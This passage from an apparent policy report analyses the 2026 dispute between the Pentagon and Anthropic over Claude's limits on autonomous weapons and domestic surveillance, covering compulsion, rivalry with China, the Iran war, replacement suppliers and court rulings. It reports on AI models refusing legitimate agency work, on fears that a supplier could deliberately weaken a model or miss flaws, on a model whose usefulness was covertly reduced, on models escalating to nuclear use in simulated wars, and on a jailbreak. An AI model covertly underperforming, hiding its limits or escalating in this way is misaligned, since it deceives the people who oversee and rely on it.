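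An order under the Defense Production Act would also get less review beforehand. The FBI needed a judge's approval before Apple had to do anything, and the judge could limit the order to one phone. Under the Act, the executive issues the order itself, and the company has to comply or go to court. An officer could demand a model for general use without first showing anyone which refusals had obstructed which missions.

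Retraining a model also differs from writing the software the FBI wanted from Apple. That software had one purpose, and the FBI would have known within hours or days whether it worked. Nobody can check a retrained model that way. If Claude stops refusing to discuss nerve agents with a military chemist, testers still have to find out whether it will now help a different user make one. If it still refuses some requests, the Pentagon might not be able to tell whether Anthropic did a poor job deliberately or found the task hard.

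That uncertainty would matter more with each new version. The FBI needed Apple's engineers for a few weeks to open the phone, but the Pentagon would need Anthropic's engineers again whenever it wanted a newer Claude. A court can order a company to do the work, but individual engineers can resign, and a judge would find it hard to tell how carefully the rest are working.

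## Do self-imposed limits weaken a country against its rivals?

Hegseth's January memorandum treats military AI as a race, and a supplier's limits look like a disadvantage if the other side has none. The strategic argument for overriding them rests on three claims: that China and other rivals face fewer limits, that the limits meaningfully reduce US military capability, and that compelling or excluding a supplier recovers more than it loses. The evidence about China is fairly good. The evidence that the limits had greatly reduced US capability by 2026 is weak, and the value of compulsion or exclusion depends mostly on how far the Pentagon can trust the supplier.

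### What a Chinese company can refuse

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work, and it lets the intelligence agencies ask them for help. The duty applies only "in accordance with the law" and covers only intelligence work, which is just part of what an army does. But a company that objected would have little hope of defeating the security services in courts that answer to the Communist Party, whereas in the United States Anthropic took the Pentagon to court twice and won once.

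China also has a policy called military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s. It aims to bring civilian technology, researchers and money into military projects, often through subsidies and contracts. Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, warned Americans against assuming that the policy already worked as planned.

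More recent procurement records suggest some progress. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts came from outside the traditional state-owned defence sector. Reuters (2025), in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, found a dozen army tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat support by itself. These records are better evidence of intent than of capability, because tenders show what an army wants and arms makers exaggerate.

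DeepSeek once had a restriction much broader than Anthropic's. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, forbade military use "in any way". A month later, DeepSeek released its R1 model under a standard open licence with no such clause. The V3 clause would have been very hard to enforce, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot see who runs them.

Chinese AI suppliers probably place fewer restrictions on their military than American suppliers place on theirs. But in a war, each military would use the best tools available to it, so one American company's refusal would weaken the American side only if no other American supplier would do the job.

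### The limits China sets for itself

The Chinese government restricts AI heavily, though mostly for political reasons. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt organisations that don't offer a service to the public, so they leave the army alone. (A model trained to avoid sensitive subjects might still be a poor tool for an intelligence analyst who has to write about them.)

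In 2022 China proposed at the United Nations that countries ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in its effects, and capable of learning in ways that exceed human expectations. An army could build a drone that picks its own targets and still comply by giving it an off switch. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires more, although the Pentagon can rewrite it.

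Chinese officers also have practical doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a review of Chinese defence journals, found that some writers worried that AI systems would prove untrustworthy in combat and that the army lacked the data to train and test them. An army has its own reasons not to hand decisions to unreliable software, because it could lose battles if the software fails.

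Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He told CNBC that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.

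*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. By China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent didn't define a "major" action, so a drone that finds and kills one soldier by itself might be allowed. When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House did include it in its written summary of the meeting. The two governments can work out the details through the channel they agreed to set up at their September summit, described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set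 up AI safety channel*.

Bessent's account complicates the strategic argument. Nine months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over limits that included a ban on strikes without a human decision, Bessent, a member of the same administration, presented a similar principle as a diplomatic success. The administration can reply that a promise between governments restrains both sides, whereas Anthropic's ban restrained only the United States. That is a good reply if China keeps its promise, but nobody has announced a way to verify that it does.

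### What the two bans cost the military

The best test of whether self-imposed limits weaken a country came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Claude worked inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then identified the unit best placed to strike each target.

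Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. By 6 April the command had reportedly struck 13,000 targets. Anthropic's two bans were in force throughout but did not prevent this, because the weapons ban allowed Claude to propose targets as long as a person decided whether to strike.

The facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California include no military task that the government said either ban had stopped. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that, apart from the contract talks, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were unrelated to either ban.

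A ban can restrict a military without ever blocking a request, because officers who know the rules won't plan a forbidden mission. But the Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things the bans covered. Michael's examples of blocked uses, the drone swarm and the hypersonic missiles, were hypothetical emergencies. If the denials were honest, the bans had little effect on the Pentagon's work in 2026, but it lost the option to do those things later.

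That option could become valuable in a war over Taiwan, for example, where an enemy might jam the radio links between drones and their operators. A drone that could choose its own targets would keep fighting, but it would lose contact with any model running in a data centre, so it would need software small enough to run on board. Anthropic's ban would matter only if that software were Claude. Automatic defence doesn't depend on language models either. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect and fire on incoming missiles by itself for decades.

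The war in Iran also gives some reason to doubt that faster targeting was what the military lacked. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that his list of targets was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Autonomy might be worth more in a war against China, which would have more targets and could strike back at the same pace.

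The surveillance ban has even less to do with rivals, because it didn't restrict foreign intelligence work. At most, it might hinder the search for foreign spies inside the United States, and the Pentagon hasn't publicly argued that this search requires data on whole populations.

### The Minab strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The Senate Armed Services Committee had tried to force their release with a draft provision that would limit Hegseth's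 travel money until then, Amnesty International USA reported.

Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike in June. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. But he said the use had not violated the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that he couldn't know whether a human had really decided without knowing how the military had used Claude. That objection is sound about the facts of the strike, but Amodei's answer still clarifies the rule. If an officer approved the strike, Anthropic's weapons ban allowed it, whatever Claude had contributed.

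The ban left the military free to use Claude in the most intensive bombing campaign it has fought with AI, and it would have done little to protect the children in Minab. People who think Anthropic's limits crippled the military and people who think they protected civilians both overestimate their effect.

Accounts of the cause differ. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, after it had stopped being a naval facility, but that the military's systems were not connected and nobody planning the strike saw the note. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. O'Connor cites reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, since a system that ranks targets quickly will do so even when its information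 is outdated. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had also drastically cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such errors.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike, which may leave people little time to catch a mistake. Other people may review the plan afterwards, and Sankar denied that AI picks the targets. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, shared a worry with many critics: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

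### How language models behave in simulated wars

If Claude had been reliable enough to choose targets alone, forbidding it to do so would have wasted a real capability. Public research mostly supports Amodei's doubts, although the models tested are now old.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is the closest study to the disputed use. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises in which the models chose targets over several turns. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates between 17 and 67 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.9 for Gemini. The models also accepted more civilian deaths as the crises went on, which is worrying in a system meant to work without supervision.

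Jensen and colleagues (2025) built the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, a set of 400 scenarios written by experts, to compare the foreign policy advice of seven models. Three of the models, including one from China's Alibaba, recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A military that replaces one supplier's model with another's may therefore unintentionally change the advice it gets.

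In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence. Anthropic's emphasis on safety did not keep its model, Claude, out of simulated nuclear war.

None of these studies shows how a model would perform in an actual weapon. A model in a simulation may respond as if the scenario were fiction. The researchers used ordinary commercial models, whereas the Pentagon would adapt and test its own, and newer models may do much better. People make terrible mistakes too, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A fair test would give current models and trained officers the same targeting problems and compare their errors.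 Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence supports testing before the military lets a model strike on its own, and it gives no reason to think that the ban deprived the military of a working capability in 2026.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and took about seven months. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A replacement had already supported combat by June, when the government said in a court filing that it had used xAI's Grok in strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*).

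Sankar said in October that the change had no operational impact. By then the Pentagon was also using open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Both men had reasons to say the move went well, because Michael led the break with Anthropic and Sankar sells Maven to the Pentagon. The soldiers were probably also comparing new OpenAI models with a version of Claude that the Pentagon had stopped updating. Still, neither the Pentagon nor its critics have pointed to an operation that failed because Claude was unavailable.

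An unnamed official told Vincent that Claude at home took 20 minutes to do a task that took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which couldn't run AI agents or connect to email. Putting Claude on that platform wouldn't have solved those problems, so the comparison doesn't show that the exclusion hurt.

The successful replacement weakens both sides' claims. If other models can do the work, Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI, and the Pentagon did not need to compel access. But it is also harder for Anthropic's supporters to argue that excluding the company badly damaged national defence.

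The exclusion may still put the Pentagon at a disadvantage later. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, because the leader in AI changes every month or even every week. That is also a reason not to permanently exclude a leading company. The Pentagon had been asking four leading laboratories to accept "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). If each of the four were equally likely to have the best model, excluding one would leave the Pentagon without the best model a quarter of the time.

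### The government's interest in Mythos

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were asking Anthropic for its newest model, Mythos, which was built for general use but was especially good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing it outside the company. According to Anthropic's evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

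On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials for talks described in Anthropic's evidence as "productive and constructive". According to news reports from about that time, the White House budget office was writing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA was joining the National Security Agency in deploying it. The August ruling described the discussions about Mythos as ongoing.

A government can consistently want a company's help with defensive cybersecurity and keep its products out of weapons, since a failure in one has different consequences from a failure in the other. But checking critical software for weaknesses still requires a good deal of trust, because a supplier that wanted to harm the country could miss a flaw on purpose. The officials who wanted Mythos evidently thought either that Anthropic wouldn't do this or that the benefits were worth the risk.

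The episode also shows the harm a complete exclusion could do. Replacing Claude in Maven was possible because several companies had comparable models. When one developer is ahead in a particular field, even for a few months, there may be no alternative. Compelled access would give the Pentagon that developer's current model, but not early briefings on the next one.

### Whether strong firms would avoid defence work

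According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner in the Pentagon's Project Maven but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work. The Pentagon lost access to one of the world's strongest AI companies for that project, but Palantir took over, and by 2026 Google was supplying the Pentagon with AI again.

After Anthropic's exclusion, executives at other companies may decide that working with the Pentagon isn't worth the risk of a public attack by the president if they later disagree about terms, or they may hurry to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced a classified deal within hours, then added limits on surveillance after protests from its staff and the public, according to Scientific American. The short-term evidence favours the Pentagon, because its main suppliers stayed. But the companies most likely to be deterred are those that have not yet started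 defence work, and firms that never apply are hard to count.

### An illustrative comparison

A rough calculation can show which of these considerations matters most. Every number below is invented for illustration.

Suppose a year of military AI work is worth 100 points, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the military will urgently need something its supplier forbids. If Claude is the only model it has, the military loses 40 points by going without. If another supplier can do the job, the loss is only 4 points, from delay and lower quality. Excluding Claude loses 3 points to the changeover and 1 to weaker tools. It also creates a 5 per cent chance that a strong company avoids defence work, which would lose 20 points. Forcing the supplier to comply leads to a legal fight and reluctant engineers, and makes companies more likely to stay away.

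| Choice | Forbidden use needed | Changeover or legal fight | Weaker tools | Firms staying away | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Claude alone, with its limits | 5% × 40 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Keep Claude and add a supplier without the limits | 5% × 4 = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Exclude Claude and use other suppliers | 5% × 4 = 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 5% × 20 = 1 | 5.2 |
| Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits | 5% × 4 = 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 15% × 20 = 3 | 6.2 |

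If the Pentagon had to choose between relying on Claude alone and excluding it, exclusion would be the better choice once the chance of needing a forbidden use rose above about 14 per cent a year. But the Pentagon could also keep Claude and add a second supplier, which would handle the forbidden uses as well as it would if Claude were excluded. A higher chance of needing those uses therefore doesn't strengthen the case for exclusion.

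Distrust could reverse the result. Suppose that keeping Claude adds some risk, beyond that of other models, of a failure in the middle of a lawful operation, and that such a failure would lose 60 points. Exclusion avoids that loss but gives up 4 points compared with keeping Claude alongside a second supplier, so it is worthwhile only if the added risk is more than about one in 15 each year. Someone who thinks Anthropic might sabotage its next model could believe the risk is that high, but someone who accepts the San Francisco court's view of the evidence would put it far lower. Distrust doesn't help the case for compulsion, because the same people would still build the model.

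The strategic argument for exclusion therefore depends, like the supply chain designation, on whether Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to make a model fail. China's lack of limits can make a failure more damaging, but it is not evidence of how likely Anthropic is to cause one.

### Racing and accidents

The Pentagon can answer that a yearly calculation leaves out competition with rivals. If China lets its weapons act in seconds and the United States waits for a person to approve each shot, American forces may lose before anyone decides whether to fire. On this view, a country has to drop its limits when its rival does, even if it would prefer that both kept them.

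The counterargument is that each side's haste makes the other less safe. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster that harms everyone. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can better information about each other's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners. The model is about developing AI, but a similar problem arises when armies use AI.

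Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a country gains 3 points and its rival loses 3 if it alone removes human checks. Suppose also that each country that removes its checks creates a risk of accidental war, and that both countries lose 2 points as a result. If one country removes its checks, it ends up 1 point ahead of where it started and its rival ends up 5 points behind. If both do, neither gains an advantage and both lose 4 points. Each country does better by removing its checks whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

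This supports the Pentagon's fear of falling behind only if removing the checks gives an advantage. If the expected loss from an accident were 4 points instead of 2, a country would lose by removing its checks even when its rival kept them. Matching China would then add a second source of accidents. So the reliability of the models matters here too. In Payne's games, threats between the models led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which is not reassuring.

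The United States and China could avoid this problem with an agreement they both trusted, but that trust is harder to establish for software than for missiles. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an operator could switch between the two modes with a software setting. Trump and Xi's unwritten understanding does not yet resolve this difficulty. Each government could start by publishing its rules on who must approve a strike. This would not prove compliance, but it would give the other government specific rules to ask about after an incident.

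## Effects on other AI providers and contractors

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies were ready to supply a replacement. Those companies now have to decide which usage limits, if any, they can keep. They can learn some of what the government may do to them from the court rulings, but they have probably learned more from watching what happened to Anthropic.

### What the rulings bind

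Judge Lin's August judgment protects Anthropic, but other judges don't have to follow it. A second company designated under Section 3252 could cite her reasoning but would still have to bring its own lawsuit. If the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment on appeal, its ruling would bind federal trial courts across the western states.

The September ruling reaches further because later panels of the D.C. Circuit must follow it and no other court of appeals can review a Section 4713 exclusion. The majority's broad definition of a supply chain risk therefore applies nationwide unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. The statute also lets the heads of other agencies, not only the defence secretary, exclude suppliers. A civilian department would have to make the same written findings about national security, and it might get less deference than the Pentagon got in wartime.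 But it would not have to show that the supplier meant any harm.

One procedural holding may matter to smaller firms as much as the definition does. Anthropic had argued that Hegseth skipped the advance notice the law requires. The majority held that any such error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" to the decision (quoted in Bot Mutiny). An agency can therefore exclude a supplier, hear and reject its objections afterward, and cite that rejection as proof that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. Anthropic could afford the months of legal work this took, but a start-up whose main customer is the Pentagon might run out of money before the process ended.

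The majority did not have to decide whether refusing a contract term would have been enough on its own, because the case also involved a model trained to decline some tasks. It also did not consider compelled access.

### What companies learned from watching

Hegseth carried out his threat within a week of making it. Anthropic waited six months for a final judgment in San Francisco, and although it won, it still had no Pentagon business. An executive at another company could reasonably conclude that winning in court does little good if the customer has left by then.

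CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, called the 2018 law as now interpreted a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". Anthropic similarly argued in its rehearing petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both have an interest in describing the danger as large. But the threat can be effective even if the Pentagon never carries it out again and its negotiators never mention it.

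Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. That would be an odd result, because the decision accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy. The public and Congress would also know less about what the military asks AI companies to permit. Almost everything known about the "all lawful uses" negotiations became public because Anthropic refused and then sued.

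### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether it kept Anthropic's two limits. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told his staff in a memo that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said was "just straight up lies". The two men run competing companies, so the contract is a better guide than either man's account. OpenAI published extracts from it on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion.

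The extracts allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Anthropic's ban would have prohibited using Claude in a weapon that picks its own targets, but OpenAI's clause probably would not prohibit using its model in one, since Directive 3000.09 can allow such weapons.

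OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive when it describes how the Pentagon must test such systems, but the sentence on human control gives no date. Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June, so the Pentagon and OpenAI could interpret that sentence differently.

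OpenAI's surveillance terms became stricter after the protests. The first extracts mostly listed existing laws. In early March, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this covers deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data. That goes beyond what the law clearly forbids, and it would seem to rule out the project of profiling a whole city from phone records. The weak points are the word "intentionally", which may leave room for data on Americans collected incidentally, and an opening phrase that ties the ban to applicable law.

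OpenAI kept a surveillance limit close to Anthropic's but gave up most of the weapons limit. It also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems alongside them, and involve staff with security clearances. Cloud-only access keeps the models out of weapons that have to work without a radio link, even if the contract would allow that use.

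The March wording is awkward for the Pentagon, whose officials had said days earlier that no supplier could add restrictions to those in the law. It then accepted a restriction on buying data, although Congress has never passed one. The Pentagon can answer that the clause only states how it understands the law. If so, it could have offered Anthropic the same clause, which might have settled half the dispute.

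### Google, xAI and later suppliers

Press reports in April described a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the AI is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google reportedly has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, so these limits look more like a statement of expectations than a ban Google could enforce. Google reportedly also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

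xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the Pentagon's standard in February, before the break with Anthropic, and announced no limits of its own. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the start-up Reflection AI, for "lawful operational use". The announcement did not include the contracts, so some of these companies may have negotiated wording like OpenAI's.

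| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its last offer) | Everything except two uses | Banned | Mass surveillance banned | Trained refusals; no system able to block requests |
| OpenAI (published extracts) | All lawful purposes | Banned only where law or policy requires human control | Intentional surveillance banned, including with purchased data | OpenAI runs them, through the cloud |
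| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | Google adjusts them on request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit announced | No separate limit announced | Not public |

Hegseth had told Amodei that no other vendor had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI's and Google's terms show that at least those two did raise the subject, although they accepted less than Anthropic wanted.

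### The clause in civilian purchasing

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, published a draft clause for AI contracts. It would have required suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose and prohibited the systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The second requirement goes further than Hegseth's January memorandum, which objected to usage policies, because it also covers refusals trained into the model. After industry objected, the agency extended the comment period and left the clause out of the next update to its main purchasing schedule.

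The draft is not binding, but it shows that "all lawful uses" had begun to spread beyond the military. The argument for such a clause is weaker for civilian agencies, because a tax or benefits office doesn't have to repel an attack and can usually wait while a supplier fixes an unnecessary refusal. Civilian agencies also hold far more information about Americans than the Pentagon does, so a supplier's limit on surveillance protects more information there. The draft would help in cases like the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Anthropic fixed those without such a clause.

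### Evidence of harm

More than a hundred worried business customers sent inquiries to Anthropic. The company told the San Francisco court that it expected to lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. The government did not rebut this forecast.

The forecast covers only one part of Anthropic's business and assumes that every measure would take effect, including Hegseth's ban on private dealings with the company. Lin's injunction prevented that, but the narrower exclusion upheld in Washington still puts much of the defence revenue at risk.

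Other companies faced disruption too. According to the court, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's model. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). In a June brief, Industry Trade Associations (2026), four technology trade groups said contractors had spent months working out what social media posts and shifting official statements required of them, and some had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. The groups warned that technology firms would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk.

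These groups supported Anthropic, and their members had an obvious interest in keeping their own commercial terms. Their complaint about uncertainty is still believable. The government later told Lin that Hegseth couldn't have meant his ban on private business literally, but contractors had no safe way of knowing that in March.

The brief also points out a conflict with older policy. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial technology where they can, to avoid the expense of designing their own. These products come with commercial terms, and if the Pentagon may treat an unwelcome term as a security risk, it loses some of the benefit of buying them.

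Even a lawful and limited exclusion can lead contractors to drop a provider altogether. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth $200,000 a year more to a contractor's civilian business than the next best model, but keeping it out of the company's defence work costs $300,000 a year in separate systems, training and audits. The contractor will then drop Claude everywhere, and Anthropic will lose a customer that the law allowed it to keep.

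### Why Anthropic's growth doesn't settle it

Anthropic prospered after the March injunction. Goldman (2026) reported that it filed confidentially to go public around the start of June, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described it that month as a $965 billion company. In April the D.C. Circuit had called the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and Anthropic's later growth seems to support that description.

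The injunction was in force while Anthropic grew, so its growth is weak evidence of what the full set of measures would have done. Customers also wanted its new models for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon, and a company can grow quickly while losing sales it would otherwise have made. After the September ruling, Anthropic still said that the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's overall value doesn't measure those losses, so testing the claim would require comparing its sales to defence contractors with those of a similar company that was never designated.

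Anthropic's growth is a poor guide to what would happen to other suppliers that refused the government's terms. Anthropic could refuse because most of its income came from commercial customers. A firm that gets four-fifths of its revenue from the Pentagon would risk its existence by refusing. The companies that need defence work least are therefore best able to keep their usage limits. Specialised defence firms have the strongest reasons to sign, and their products are more likely to end up in weapons.

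### Accept the clause, stay away or train the limits in

Accepting the clause is the easiest course for most suppliers. It removes the immediate cause of Anthropic's trouble, and OpenAI's contract suggests that a company can still obtain some limits if it words them as descriptions of existing law. But signing doesn't fully protect a supplier, because under the majority's reading, a model that declines tasks because of its training can be a supply chain risk whatever its maker has signed. OpenAI's arrangement arguably fits that definition better than Anthropic's contractual bans did, since OpenAI runs safety systems that might intervene while the Pentagon is using the model. OpenAI is safe as long as the secretary doesn't find it necessary to exclude the company.

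A company can avoid the Pentagon instead. This no longer keeps it entirely out of the dispute, because defence contractors may want to build its model into their products, and other agencies may adopt the same clause. A supplier that forbids all military use also has less influence over how armed forces use AI than one that negotiates over two uses. But companies with plenty of other customers can make this choice, and a company that never becomes important to the military is less likely to be threatened for leaving.

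The third option is to drop the contractual limits and train the model to refuse. The September ruling makes this the legally riskiest of the three. The majority relied on the restrictions encoded in Claude and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, which a purely contractual limit can't cause. The option would still let the company sign what the Pentagon wants, avoid a public quarrel, and have a safeguard that works even if an officer ignores the rules.

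The majority's reading also gives companies little incentive to be open. If motive doesn't matter, a developer meets the definition whether it publishes its model's refusals or hides them, and publishing them makes it easier for the Pentagon to object. That could push companies towards limits that customers discover only by accident. The government says it fears exactly this, and Lawfare describes the government's concern as being about undisclosed guardrails built into Anthropic's products.

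Anthropic gave that concern some support in June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model, with a policy that, according to Goldman, covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Critics objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. The episode involved a commercial product, and there is no sign of anything similar in Claude Gov. Still, it shows that the company was willing to weaken a model's answers without telling users, which is hard to reconcile with its argument in court that it always states its limits openly. Users also found out quickly, which suggests that a rival hiding its limits from the Pentagon would risk being discovered.

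A company that wants to train a limit into its model would do best to tell the Pentagon about it before signing, show test results for legitimate tasks that come close to the limit, and agree on who can approve changes. These steps don't take the company outside the majority's definition, but they make it much harder for a secretary to justify the required finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

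### The June withdrawal order

On 12 June, three months after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Commerce thought the models were not restricted enough. According to a Reuters report reposted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

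The trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #173*, officials telephoned Amodei and were not satisfied with his explanation of why he saw no need to shut the model down. Anthropic's staff flew to Washington for talks the following Monday, and the models returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had used no formal test or agreed threshold. It added that the earlier dispute made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt a company that officials disliked.

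The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access alone does not count as a release. The department might have classified the models themselves as controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

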